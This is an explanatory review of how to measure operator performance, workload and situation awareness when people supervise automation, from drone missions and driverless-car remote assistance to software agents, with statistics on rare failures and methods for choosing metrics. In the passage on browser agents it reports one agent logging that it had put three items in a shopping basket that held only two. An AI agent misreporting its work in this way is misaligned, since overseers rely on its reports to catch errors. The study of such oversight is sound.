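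A fan-out figure is therefore useful only when the conditions behind it are reported too. "Six drones" could mean that output stops rising at six, that the operator can still name every drone in danger, or that she can cope when two of them lose their signal. For the station with four drones, coping with two lost signals is probably the most important. The designer can test it by making two drones fail at once, then repeating the test with more drones until the operator no longer recovers both in time.

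## What changes when the automation seldom needs help?

Making two drones fail at once is a good test when drones often need help. As automation improves, failures become so rare that an operator may go months without one, and researchers learn little from ordinary missions about how she would respond. Suppose new software reroutes threatened drones and fails once in every 1,000 threats. With two threats a minute, a half-hour mission contains 60 threats, so the software fails about once in 17 missions. If 20 operators each fly one mission, the researcher should expect 1.2 failures in total and has a 30 per cent chance of seeing none.

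The average mission score will look excellent whether or not the operators are paying attention. Suppose the software fails on 0.1 per cent of threats. The team will handle 99.98 per cent of threats safely if the operators catch 80 per cent of those failures, and 99.9 per cent if they catch none. Over 100,000 threats, the team would lose 20 drones in the first case and 100 in the second.

The software may still be worth having. An operator who rerouted every drone by hand and missed 1 per cent of threats would lose 1,000 drones over the same period. A designer therefore needs to know both how often the automation fails and how often the operator misses a failure. The designer can measure the first rate on routine missions but can learn almost nothing about the second from them.

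### Eighteen experiments on degrees of automation

More automation may help while it works but make things worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the main evidence for it, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Three of them wrote that meta-analysis with Huiyang Li.

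The meta-analysis compared degrees of automation. The degree is higher when automation does more of the work within one of the four stages of information processing, or takes over a later stage. For example, software that proposes detours has a higher degree of automation than software that only highlights threatened routes, and software that flies the detours has a higher degree still.

For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when they are reversed and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the averages.

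| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Secondary-task performance while it works | 8 | +0.29 | Better |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | Lower |
| Situation awareness (SA) | 11 | −0.29 | Worse |

Only the first result is strong. Workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. SA fell in five, rose in two and did not change in four. The average effect on SA was barely significant (p = 0.049) in a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect in only one direction. The average effect on workload just missed significance (p = 0.056).

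Tau also measures how consistently the results follow the degree of automation, not how large the differences are. A designer cannot use a tau of −0.34 to predict how many more drones operators will lose. The researchers counted every non-significant difference as a tie, so they could have missed a real effect in a small experiment.

The drawbacks seemed to begin when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included both kinds of automation, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. One explanation is that people stay informed by making choices themselves, as the lunar route planners seemed to do when they had less automation.

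Designers have good reason to be careful at this boundary, but the evidence for it is thin. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, judging by their individual results. The researchers also found no risk-free degree of automation, because each step up seemed to add some risk.

### Does the trade-off apply to experts?

Most of the 18 experiments used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) instead tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. SA rose with the degree of automation, and the predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

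Wickens and colleagues object that the automation in this experiment, a computerised system that helped crews follow procedures, never failed. A valve in the plant failed instead. Software that helps people manage faults might well make them better at handling a stuck valve, but that improvement would not show what happens when the software gives wrong advice.

They also criticize the SA measure, which asked crews how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study also did not measure routine performance, and eight crews in each ordering of the conditions may have been too few to detect a difference. In their ratings, the crews reported more problems with losing touch with the process as automation increased.

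The objection about which system failed is the strongest. It limits what we can conclude from the experiment about the lumberjack effect, but the result is still useful, since a plant designer needs crews to notice stuck valves as well as software faults. The criticism of the SA measure also applies partly to the meta-analysis, because it combined direct tests such as SAGAT with self-ratings and with errors that might have had other causes.

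Jamieson and Skraaning had earlier objected more broadly that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. If so, more laboratory experiments would not show how a nuclear crew will behave. But their objection is a reason to run more tests with experts, and one experiment with a disputed design cannot settle the matter.

Results from other kinds of machine are mixed too. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021), people did better with more automation in a simple task and with less in a complex task, where the automation failed more often. That fits the lumberjack effect. SA showed the opposite pattern. It was better with less automation in the simple task and with more in the complex one, where people seemed to detect obstacles more easily. Loss of SA therefore cannot fully explain why more automation hurt performance in the complex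 task.

### Can a better display remove the cost?

If operators handle failures badly because they have lost track of the situation, a display that keeps them informed should help. According to slides from NASA, transparency that supports SA can reduce the problems that a high degree of automation causes when it fails. For example, the drone software could show which threats it has detected and the reason for each detour, so the operator could notice a threat it had missed. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that the type of display changed the trade-off, but it had too few experiments to rule out an effect.

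A display that helps people notice automation failures can also make them more likely to miss a failure when the display fails too. In a simulated air traffic control experiment, 192 participants had software that highlighted aircraft on course for a conflict, software that resolved conflicts by itself, or both. The automation failed once. When only the resolving software failed, people who also had highlighting noticed about 24 seconds sooner than people without it, and fewer of them missed the failure. When the highlighting failed as well, the share of people who missed the failure was 15 percentage points higher than among those who had never had highlighting.

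Participants who had only the highlighting did worst, and when it failed, their miss rate was 42 points higher than that of people whose resolving software failed. This doesn't fit the simple version of the lumberjack effect, because highlighting is the lower degree of automation. A likely reason is that people searched for conflicts only among the highlighted aircraft. A drone operator whose map shows threatened routes in red may likewise stop checking the other routes.

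### What passive monitoring does to people

Watching for something that almost never happens requires vigilance, which tends to fade with time. A lighter workload does not necessarily leave the operator with more attention for the task. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) gave participants software that detected and resolved conflicts in simulated air traffic control. The participants' workload ratings fell, but they felt less engaged and did no better on the parts of the job they still did by hand. Their trust in the software also grew while it kept working.

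Growing trust can slow an operator's response when automation fails. In *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2024), participants periodically rated their trust, workload and fatigue while software helped them detect conflicts. Among people with average or high trust, those whose trust rose above their own usual level were slower to respond when the software next missed a conflict. Workload ratings did not predict how well people responded, so a designer who monitored only workload would have missed this warning.

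MITRE's *Lessons lost* describes a 1977 experiment that also found a weak link with workload. Fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft under control that ranged from fully manual to fully automatic. Stronger wind raised their workload and made them slower to detect failures, but detection time did not rise steadily with workload. Reducing a pilot's workload therefore does not guarantee that the pilot will notice a failure sooner.

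Automation also lets people do other things. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers who were busy with other tasks while using automation had poorer situation awareness than manual drivers. Workload is less predictable. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies find an unsuitable level of workload with partial automation, while others find about the same level as in manual driving. One reason could be that some drivers keep watching the road, which is tedious, while others turn to a different task, such as looking at a phone.

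### One failure per person

Researchers can plant a failure so that every participant meets one. Suppose the rerouting software fails once for each of 20 operators, and four of them miss it. The miss rate is 20 per cent, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 44 per cent. Four or more misses would be very unlikely if the true rate were 6 per cent, and so would four or fewer if it were 44 per cent.

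Comparing two designs is harder still, because even a large difference between small groups may not be statistically significant. If 4 of 20 operators miss the failure with one map and 10 of 20 miss it with another, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives p ≈ 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even if none of the 20 operators misses the failure, the true miss rate could be as high as 17 per cent.

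Giving each operator ten failures would produce 200 results, but these are not worth 200 separate people, because an inattentive operator is likely to miss several. The usual correction is

effective sample = total results / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of failures per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. With ten failures each and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 results are worth about 200/(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 54 independent ones. The operators also stop being naive after the first failure. They now know that the software can fail, so the other nine results describe people who are on the alert.

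### What each remedy distorts

Even a single planted failure can be misleading if operators expect it. Bowden and colleagues told participants when the software was likely to be more or less reliable, then made it fail once. People were better at detecting the failure when they expected low reliability. Volunteers in automation experiments probably suspect that something will go wrong, so laboratory miss rates may underestimate how often operators miss failures after a year of quiet shifts. Researchers can reduce the problem by planting the failure late in a long session and not mentioning it beforehand, but they cannot easily reproduce a year of reliable service.

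Recruiting more participants narrows the confidence interval but doesn't change what those participants expect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between miss rates of 10 and 20 per cent, a researcher needs about 200 people for each design. Few laboratories can find 400 trained drone operators, so they would probably use students and short sessions instead, and the more precise estimate would describe students rather than trained operators.

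Response times are more informative than a count of misses because they distinguish an operator who notices a failure within three seconds from one who barely notices in time. But they are misleading if researchers leave out people who never respond. Suppose 16 of 20 operators notice a failure with the old map, in nine seconds on average, and 10 of 20 notice it with the new map, in seven seconds. The new map appears faster only because the slowest people have dropped out of the average. Researchers should keep these people in the analysis and record their response times as longer than the time available. They should also compare each response time with the deadline, since noticing a threat after 45 seconds doesn't help if the drone reaches it after 40.

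Researchers can collect many answers to SA questions before anything fails. If operators using one map become less able to say where the threats are, the designer has an early warning. But SA predicts performance only weakly on average, so the questions cannot replace a failure test. Asking them also changes a quiet job more than a busy one. An operator who has to answer questions every five minutes has a reason to keep checking the map, so the researcher is no longer measuring passive monitoring. One way to avoid this is to stop the mission only once, when an attentive operator should have noticed the failure, and ask what the operator knows. This yields little data per person, so the study again needs more people.

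Trust ratings may be a useful addition because they predicted slow responses in the 2024 experiment. They are quick to collect, but asking an operator every few minutes whether she trusts the software may make her trust it less.

### Watching driverless cars

Remote assistance for driverless cars could become this kind of job. Schrank (2026) describes remote assistants as people who guide a car through a difficult situation without steering, accelerating or braking. In the European Union, they must be ready to help at all times, so they wait longer when the car is more capable.

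In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell measured performance, workload and SA in 24 people who watched three, five, seven or nine simulated cars. Participants only had to decide which cars needed help and pass those to another operator. SA was best with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. Participants could cope with a temporary rise to nine without a significant loss of performance.

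With only three cars, participants tended to micromanage and called for help that the cars did not need. Low load can therefore lead people to intervene too often, as well as to pay too little attention. Unnecessary interventions can hold up traffic and waste another operator's time, but a study that counted only missed problems would not have measured them.

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) looked more closely at why people stepped in. The border around each car's video normally turned amber after the car had been stationary for ten seconds, an alert that the stop was probably temporary. Near the end of each 15-minute trial, one car stopped for much longer without this alert. People intervened more often without it, both when the car needed help and when it did not. The researchers had expected them to miss more problems.

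Bogg and Birrell suggest that the alert reassured people that the car was aware of its situation. This reassurance would be welcome when a car is waiting for a passenger but dangerous when it is really stuck. The missing colour change may also have looked like a fault, since participants had learned to expect it. Because the test always came at the end, the researchers cannot fully separate the effect of the alert from that of time.

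Participants relied heavily on the car's signals to decide when to intervene. They intervened 92 per cent of the time when it signalled for help and left it alone 94 per cent of the time when it did not. The safety of this habit depends on how often a car needs help but does not signal for it.

In the experiment, each car made a stop that might need intervention about once every ten minutes, so a person watching five cars faced one about every two minutes. If each car needed help only once in 100 hours, the same person would have to help about once every 20 hours. The finding that five to seven cars is best may not apply when cars need help that rarely.

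Physiological signals might help monitor operators during such long quiet periods without interrupting them. *Understanding Effects and Physiological Correlates of Operator Workload Across Remote Assistance Scenarios* found that heart rate and its variability changed with how often tasks arrived, and skin conductance changed with their complexity. However, these signals indicate workload, and an operator with a low workload may or may not still be watching.

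### Supervising software agents

People now also supervise software agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing code or searching the web with little help. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who ran several coding agents at once, most commonly three. The developers sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer, much as a drone operator forgets a circling drone. The agents often needed input, and one developer who ran five or six described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

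Long and colleagues then tested a dashboard that helped 16 developers plan the work and see which agents needed attention. With the dashboard, the developers completed coding tasks at a 63 per cent higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak. They also reported better SA and less effort in keeping track, but their ratings of their sense of control and of how well they could redirect an agent did not improve significantly. The study measured performance directly but relied on self-ratings for workload and SA. Faster work and a feeling of being better informed do not show that the developers would notice a serious mistake.

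*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice an agent's mistakes. Its main results cover performance and confidence, with no separate scores for workload or SA. In the first of three studies, 12 people supervised an agent that used a web browser to do three tasks at once. The person and the agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to compare the cost of aquarium passes and daily tickets. One participant believed the agent's log entry that it had put three items in an online shopping basket, although the basket contained only two.

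In the last study, 12 people checked the agent's answers with a new interface that stated what the task required and what the agent had assumed. They found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy hardly changed (0.18), but with so few people the true effect could be anything from some harm to a considerable benefit. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85), which is a reason not to judge such an interface by its users' speed or confidence.

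Supervision may also move from watching agents to checking finished work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 17 developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so they could skip live monitoring and review the result. SAGAT-style questions about the current situation would not measure much of this work. Researchers could ask developers what the agent had changed and which assumptions it had made, then compare the answers with the record.

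The participants who checked the browser agent knew that its answers might be wrong, and their task was to look for errors. A test closer to everyday use of a reliable agent would put one wrong answer in a long run of correct ones and let people decide how carefully to check. Twelve participants would be too few, because even if all of them caught the error, the true miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent.

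## How should metrics be chosen for a given operator task?

The choice of metrics depends on the study as well as on what the researchers want to know. For example, a count of missed errors is a poor measure with only 12 participants but might work well with 400. Donmez and colleagues propose five criteria: experimental constraints, understanding gained, construct validity, statistical efficiency and the efficiency of the measuring technique.

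### Five criteria

Time, money and the setting limit which metrics an experiment can use. In a simulator, researchers can blow drones off course as often as they like and measure how quickly the operator notices. They can't safely do this with real drones, so in the field they may learn more by watching what operators do. Analysis also takes time. If 20 operators each wear an eye tracker for half an hour, researchers must clean and interpret ten hours of recordings.

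A measure adds understanding if it is close to the main question, covers something the other measures leave out, or helps explain their results. If researchers already count the vans an operator finds, timing her search of every car park would probably add less than recording how she divides her attention. If they also log what she was doing whenever a drone left its course, they can account for that when they compare her reaction times with two displays.

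Construct validity is how well a measure captures the intended construct. A valid measure must be sensitive, distinguish between similar constructs, and be consistent between people. In a study by Vidulich and Hughes that Donmez and colleagues cite, about half of the participants rated their situation awareness (SA) by how much information they had attended to, and the other half by how much they thought they had missed. Two operators with the same experience could therefore give different ratings.

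Statistical efficiency depends on the number of measures, how many observations each one produces, and how clearly each separates the conditions. In the alarm study mentioned earlier (Donmez, Cummings and Graham, *Auditory Decision Aiding in Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*), 39 military participants had to notice 312 course deviations in total and missed only nine. Six of the nine misses came from people who heard a single beep for a course deviation and continuous sounds for late arrivals. The continuous sounds may have masked the beep, but nine misses are too few to test this.

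Reaction times were much more informative because there was one for nearly every deviation. A continuous sound that changed as a drone drifted helped people correct its course 1.9 seconds (19 per cent) faster. But the sound interfered with responses to late arrivals when people supervised four drones. The researchers would have missed this if they had timed only course corrections.

Researchers need fewer participants when a measure separates conditions clearly. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between two groups, they need about 26 people in each group, compared with about 100 for a difference of 0.4. Donmez and colleagues suggest other ways to detect a difference with few people, such as testing each person several times, recruiting only experienced pilots, or comparing low workload with high rather than with medium. The last two make the results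 less general.

An efficient measuring technique disturbs the operator and the task as little as possible. A head-mounted eye tracker may be uncomfortable enough to change how an operator responds, and it makes the task less realistic if she would never wear one at work.

One measure can also interfere with another. For example, freezing the simulation to ask SAGAT questions makes the operator's reaction times harder to interpret. Donmez and colleagues therefore recommend applying the criteria to the whole set of measures as well as to each one. Crandall and Cummings similarly argue that a set of metric classes should cover the system's key performance parameters, identify the limits of the people and machines, and have predictive power.

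### What an extra measure costs

Even a few extra measures raise the risk of a false positive. If researchers compare two equally good alarms on three independent measures, testing each at 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent.

Researchers can reduce this risk by using a stricter threshold, but this makes them more likely to miss a real difference. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.017 for three tests. With 20 people in each group and a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations, this stricter threshold lowers the chance of detecting the difference on one measure from about 69 to 52 per cent.

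Researchers can also use multivariate analysis of variance, which tests several measures together. Donmez and colleagues warn that this method is harder to use and tempts researchers to include irrelevant measures, which can hide the few real differences. They recommend the smallest set of measures that addresses the research question.

Researchers can reduce this problem by naming one main measure in advance. For example, if they decide that reaction time will determine which alarm is better, and use workload ratings only to help explain the result, the risk of a false positive in the main comparison stays at 5 per cent however many ratings they collect. Any surprising result from the extra measures still needs a new study to confirm it.

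### Subtracting costs from benefits

In a 2009 book chapter, Donmez and colleagues turned the five criteria into a list of possible costs and benefits. Donmez and Cummings, in *Metric Selection for Evaluating Human Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (2010), use such a list to give each measure a score:

net value = sum of (benefit weight × benefit score) − sum of (cost weight × cost score)

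The weights represent how much each benefit or cost matters in a particular study. The scores represent how well a measure provides each benefit, or how much of each cost it incurs.

For example, suppose researchers want to measure drone supervisors' workload with different sound alerts. They consider NASA-TLX, pupil size and a secondary task built into the mission. The weights and scores in this table are invented.

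| | Weight | Secondary task | NASA-TLX | Pupil size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit: validity | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Benefit: non-intrusiveness | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Benefit: coverage | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Cost: analysis | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Cost: money | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Net value | | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.48 |

Coverage is how much of the phenomenon a measure explains. Pupil size scores well on it because a camera can record changes throughout the mission. For the secondary task, the calculation is:

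- Benefits: 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.65 × 0.65 = 1.31
- Costs: 0.45 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.15 = 0.21
- Net value: 1.31 − 0.21 = 1.10

NASA-TLX scores highest with these weights, mainly because it does not interrupt the mission. But other researchers might care more about catching short peaks in workload and less about disturbing the operator. If they raise the weight for coverage to 0.95 and cut the weight for non-intrusiveness to 0.15, the secondary task scores highest, at 1.11. NASA-TLX falls to 1.02, and pupil size rises to 0.63.

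The lower weight for non-intrusiveness alone changes the winner. With the original weight for coverage, the secondary task wins whenever the weight for non-intrusiveness is below 0.225. Publishing this threshold would be more useful than publishing only the winner, because readers could see which judgement the choice depends on.

Low costs can also make up for poor validity in the formula. Suppose the researchers consider counting mouse clicks, which has low costs, runs throughout the mission and disturbs nobody, but reveals almost nothing about mental workload. They give it 0.05 for validity, 0.95 for non-intrusiveness and coverage, and 0.05 for each cost. With the original weights, its net value is 1.14, which is higher than the secondary task's. Researchers should therefore reject measures with unacceptable validity before calculating net values.

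Adding up net values is also a poor way to choose a set of measures, because the total rises with every measure whose net value is positive, even if it duplicates information from another measure. NASA-TLX and the secondary task together score about 2.3, and all three measures score 2.8. Donmez and Cummings recognise that the formula needs extra terms for such overlaps and suggest a penalty for choosing several metrics from the same class, but they don't specify how large it should be.

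### Two ways to set the weights

Donmez and Cummings tested two methods based on comparisons instead of asking people to enter weights directly, because people are better at comparing things than at judging them in isolation.

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) compares items in pairs, as the weighting step of NASA-TLX does, but it also requires a rating of how much more important one item is than the other. If a researcher rates validity twice as important as coverage, and coverage twice as important as non-intrusiveness, then to be consistent they must rate validity four times as important as non-intrusiveness. The weights are then 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, or about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

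When the answers are not perfectly consistent, AHP calculates the closest set of weights from a matrix of all the comparisons. It also calculates a consistency ratio, which by convention should not exceed 0.1. This limit can be strict. If someone rates A and B as moderately more important than C, but A as slightly more important than B, the ratio is 0.19 and the software prompts them for new answers.

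The ranking input matrix (RIM) is a grid with ten slots, from high to low importance. The user drags a marker for each criterion into a slot, and two criteria can share the same level. In the worked example, the slots are worth 0.95, 0.85 and so on down to 0.05. Users can see all their choices side by side and adjust them.

People can also use either method to score how well each measure meets each criterion, but AHP soon becomes impractical. With ten measures and ten criteria, AHP needs 45 comparisons per criterion, or 450 in all, whereas RIM needs 100 placements.

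### What 31 practitioners chose

Donmez and Cummings asked 31 human factors practitioners to choose workload measures for a hypothetical experiment based on the alarm study. The options were an embedded secondary task, NASA-TLX and pupil size. Fifteen participants had to choose one measure, and the other 16 could choose any combination. All participants made a first choice, used both AHP and RIM, saw the results and could then change their choice.

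Of the 15 people who chose one measure, ten initially picked the secondary task. RIM matched people's initial choice in 87 per cent of cases and AHP in 73 per cent, and the two methods agreed with each other in 87 per cent. Of the 16 people who could choose several measures, nine preferred the secondary task together with NASA-TLX, the pair used in the alarm study.

AHP took 435 seconds longer than RIM on average, an increase of 73 per cent. Participants also had trouble with its consistency check, which prompted them to retry 48 per cent of the time when they compared three or more items. One person had to retry 14 times on a single set. Some of those who kept trying said they forgot what they were evaluating and adjusted their answers to get the consistency ratio below 0.1. The check can therefore lead people to give consistent answers that no longer represent what they think.

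Participants preferred RIM overall, and 23 of the 31 rated its usefulness at 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 18 for AHP. But RIM's speed may have a drawback, since three people said they did not always think critically while using it, and four said AHP made them think longer and in more detail.

The group that could choose several measures also had to judge how the number of measures affects the risk of a false positive. Six of the 16 got this wrong. Five indicated that fewer measures would increase the risk, and one indicated that the number made no difference. Some may have misread the interface, but three people made the same mistake with both methods. The incorrect answers were still included in the calculation, but they had little effect on the final choices because this was one criterion among many and participants gave it little weight.

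AHP and RIM may have agreed with participants' first choices because the tools captured good professional judgement, or because participants chose weights that justified what they already wanted. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it had no independent standard for the best choice. Researchers could create one by asking participants to choose metrics for past experiments whose results they do not know, then checking which metrics would have detected the important differences.

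Donmez and Cummings conclude that neither method had a substantial benefit, and that such a tool may be mainly useful for reminding researchers of the criteria. This is plausible, since participants rated the usefulness of the criteria 4.4 out of 5 on average and referred back to them several times. However, they made their first choices before reading the detailed criteria, and there was no strong evidence that either tool led them to change those choices. The experiment therefore provides no better evidence that a checklist improves decisions than that the tools do. A checklist might help more with a long list of unfamiliar measures than with three workload measures.

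### A guide for non-specialists

The SafeTeam Consortium's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025) uses the checklist approach to help people without human factors training evaluate digital assistants in aviation. Before choosing any metrics, evaluators describe the system and its setting, its users, how those users will interact with it, the effects hoped for or feared, and constraints such as time and access to users.

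Many of its criteria resemble those of Donmez and colleagues, including sensitivity, intrusiveness and practical requirements. It adds acceptability, or whether operators consider a measure valid and useful. This matters with experts, because a pilot who thinks a questionnaire is pointless may fill it in carelessly. Its other criteria are whether a measure works at every level of workload, from too little to too much, and how quickly it responds.

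The guide describes each metric on a card, with no weights or formula for choosing among them. Each card lists the metric's limitations, the equipment it requires, when to use it, and how much expertise and time it takes. The table gives some of these ratings.

| Measure | Expertise | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Novice | Low |
| Single workload rating every two to five minutes | Novice | Low |
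| NASA-TLX | Intermediate | High |
| SAGAT | Expert | High |
| Eye movements as a sign of trust | Expert | High |

These cards are probably more useful to a beginner than AHP or RIM, because they provide information that users of those weighting methods must already have. But the emphasis on ease of use limits the choice of measures. The workload section offers two self-ratings and no secondary task, although most of the practitioners who had to choose one measure initially picked a secondary task. The classifications are also worth checking, since the guide lists SAGAT as subjective even though researchers score its answers against the state of the simulation.

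The SafeTeam Consortium recommends measuring the same construct in several ways where possible, though its guide advises against using all its measures at once. Pina and colleagues warn that a second measure often leads to the same conclusion and wastes resources. A second measure is worth adding if it makes up for a known weakness of the first. For example, timed replies can reveal a peak in workload that a final rating might miss. A second measure is less useful if it has the same weakness as the first, as with two questionnaires at the end of a mission, which both depend on the operator's memory.

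### A procedure for choosing

The following procedure combines the five criteria with the metric classes described earlier. None of these studies tested it as a whole.

1. Write down the question, including the decision that depends on the answer. "Should we replace the old map?" is more useful than "How good is the new map?"
2. Analyse the task. List what the operator must notice, understand and do, and how much time she has for each.
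3. Name the failure that the study must be able to detect, such as a drone entering a threat area while the operator searches an image.
4. List one candidate measure for each metric class, then leave out any class that cannot affect the answer. Choose the main measure now.
5. Look for conflicts between measures, such as questions that interrupt a timed task.
6. Run a pilot with a few people.
7. Remove redundant measures before the main study.

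The pilot study should check whether the task is difficult enough. Pina and colleagues recommend a level at which participants make neither too few errors nor too many. If pilot participants handle 59 of 60 threats with the old map, a new map can barely improve the score, so the mission needs more threats or more drones. A pilot study can also reveal practical problems. Before the alarm study, the researchers ran a pilot with 12 people to check that the sounds were loud enough and easy to tell apart.

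A small pilot is much less helpful for finding redundant measures. If two measures correlate at 0.8 among eight people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.96. Researchers should therefore remove a measure mainly because they would use it to answer the same question as another measure, and treat the correlation as supporting evidence.

Even a well-established correlation between metrics needs interpretation. In the second lunar route-planning experiment, Pina and colleagues found a correlation of −0.48 between the time people took to find their best route and the share of time they spent searching afterwards. The measures share only about 23 per cent of their variance, and part of the correlation comes from how the researchers calculated them, because taking longer to find the best route automatically leaves a smaller share of time afterwards.

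### A busy mission with four drones

Suppose a company wants to know whether to replace its ordinary map with one that draws threatened routes in red. The company has a simulator and 24 trained operators, who each supervise four drones in half-hour missions with two threats a minute.

The task analysis shows that an operator has to notice a threat circle, work out which drone it affects, judge how long she has and draw a new route, all while searching images for vans. The metrics need to show whether she stays on an image too long, so the main one could be the percentage of threatened drones that she reroutes in time. Unlike average reaction time, this percentage takes each threat's deadline into account.

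The number of vans she finds is also essential, because an operator could protect every drone by neglecting the images. SAGAT questions about threatened routes would help explain the result, and how quickly she replies to chat messages would show whether the new map leaves her more spare capacity. Routine logs are enough to measure platform behaviour, which is the same with both maps.

The researchers could test whether operators rely too much on the red lines by including one threat near the end that the map fails to highlight. With only one result from each person, however, they would detect only a large problem.

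Each operator could fly two missions with each map, one with SAGAT freezes and one with chat messages, so that the freezes do not disturb the other measures. The researchers would take mission results only from the missions without freezes. They would vary the order so that practice and fatigue do not favour one map. This design takes two hours of flying per person, plus training and questions. If that is too long, the researchers should drop the chat messages if they are more concerned about SA, or the SAGAT questions if they are more concerned about workload.

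### A field trial with six experts

Suppose six experienced pilots are testing a new control station with real drones at a harbour. Each pilot uses both the old and the new station. The main concern is that a pilot might not notice when a drone stops moving.

The researchers can't freeze the mission or send drones into danger, but a safety pilot could make a drone hover over open ground, and the software could record how soon the participant responds. A colleague could ask SPAM questions over the radio. The pilots could give a single workload rating after each flight and explain their decisions afterwards while watching a recording. The table compares the measures for the two studies.

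| Metric class | Busy simulated mission | Field trial |
|---|---|---|
| Mission effectiveness | Threatened drones rerouted in time, vans found | Share of the harbour inspected |
| Platform behaviour | None beyond routine logs | Lost signals, battery use and unplanned stops |
| Human behaviour | Time spent on images while a threat is waiting | Time to notice a stopped drone, observers' notes |
| Precursors of behaviour | SAGAT questions, timed chat replies | Radio questions, one workload rating per flight |
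| Collaboration | Response to a threat that the map does not highlight | Interview about when the pilot trusted the station |

Platform behaviour matters more in the field because real drones lose signals and run low on power. If the researchers do not record these problems, they might blame the new station for a delay that bad reception caused. Weather and harbour traffic can also affect the results, so the researchers should record both before each flight and allow for them when they compare the stations.

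With six pilots, even a consistent improvement is hard to establish statistically. If all six respond faster with the new station, a sign test, which counts only how many pilots improved, gives p = 0.03. If one is slower, p rises to 0.22. Repeated stops would make each pilot's average response time more precise, but the results would still come from only six people.

The trial is therefore better suited to finding problems than to proving that the new station is superior. The chance that at least one of the six pilots will run into a design fault is 88 per cent if the fault would affect 30 per cent of pilots, but only 26 per cent if it would affect 5 per cent. The observers' notes and the interviews matter most because they can show what went wrong even if it happens only once. The researchers should look for rarer faults in a simulator, where they can test more people without risking a drone.
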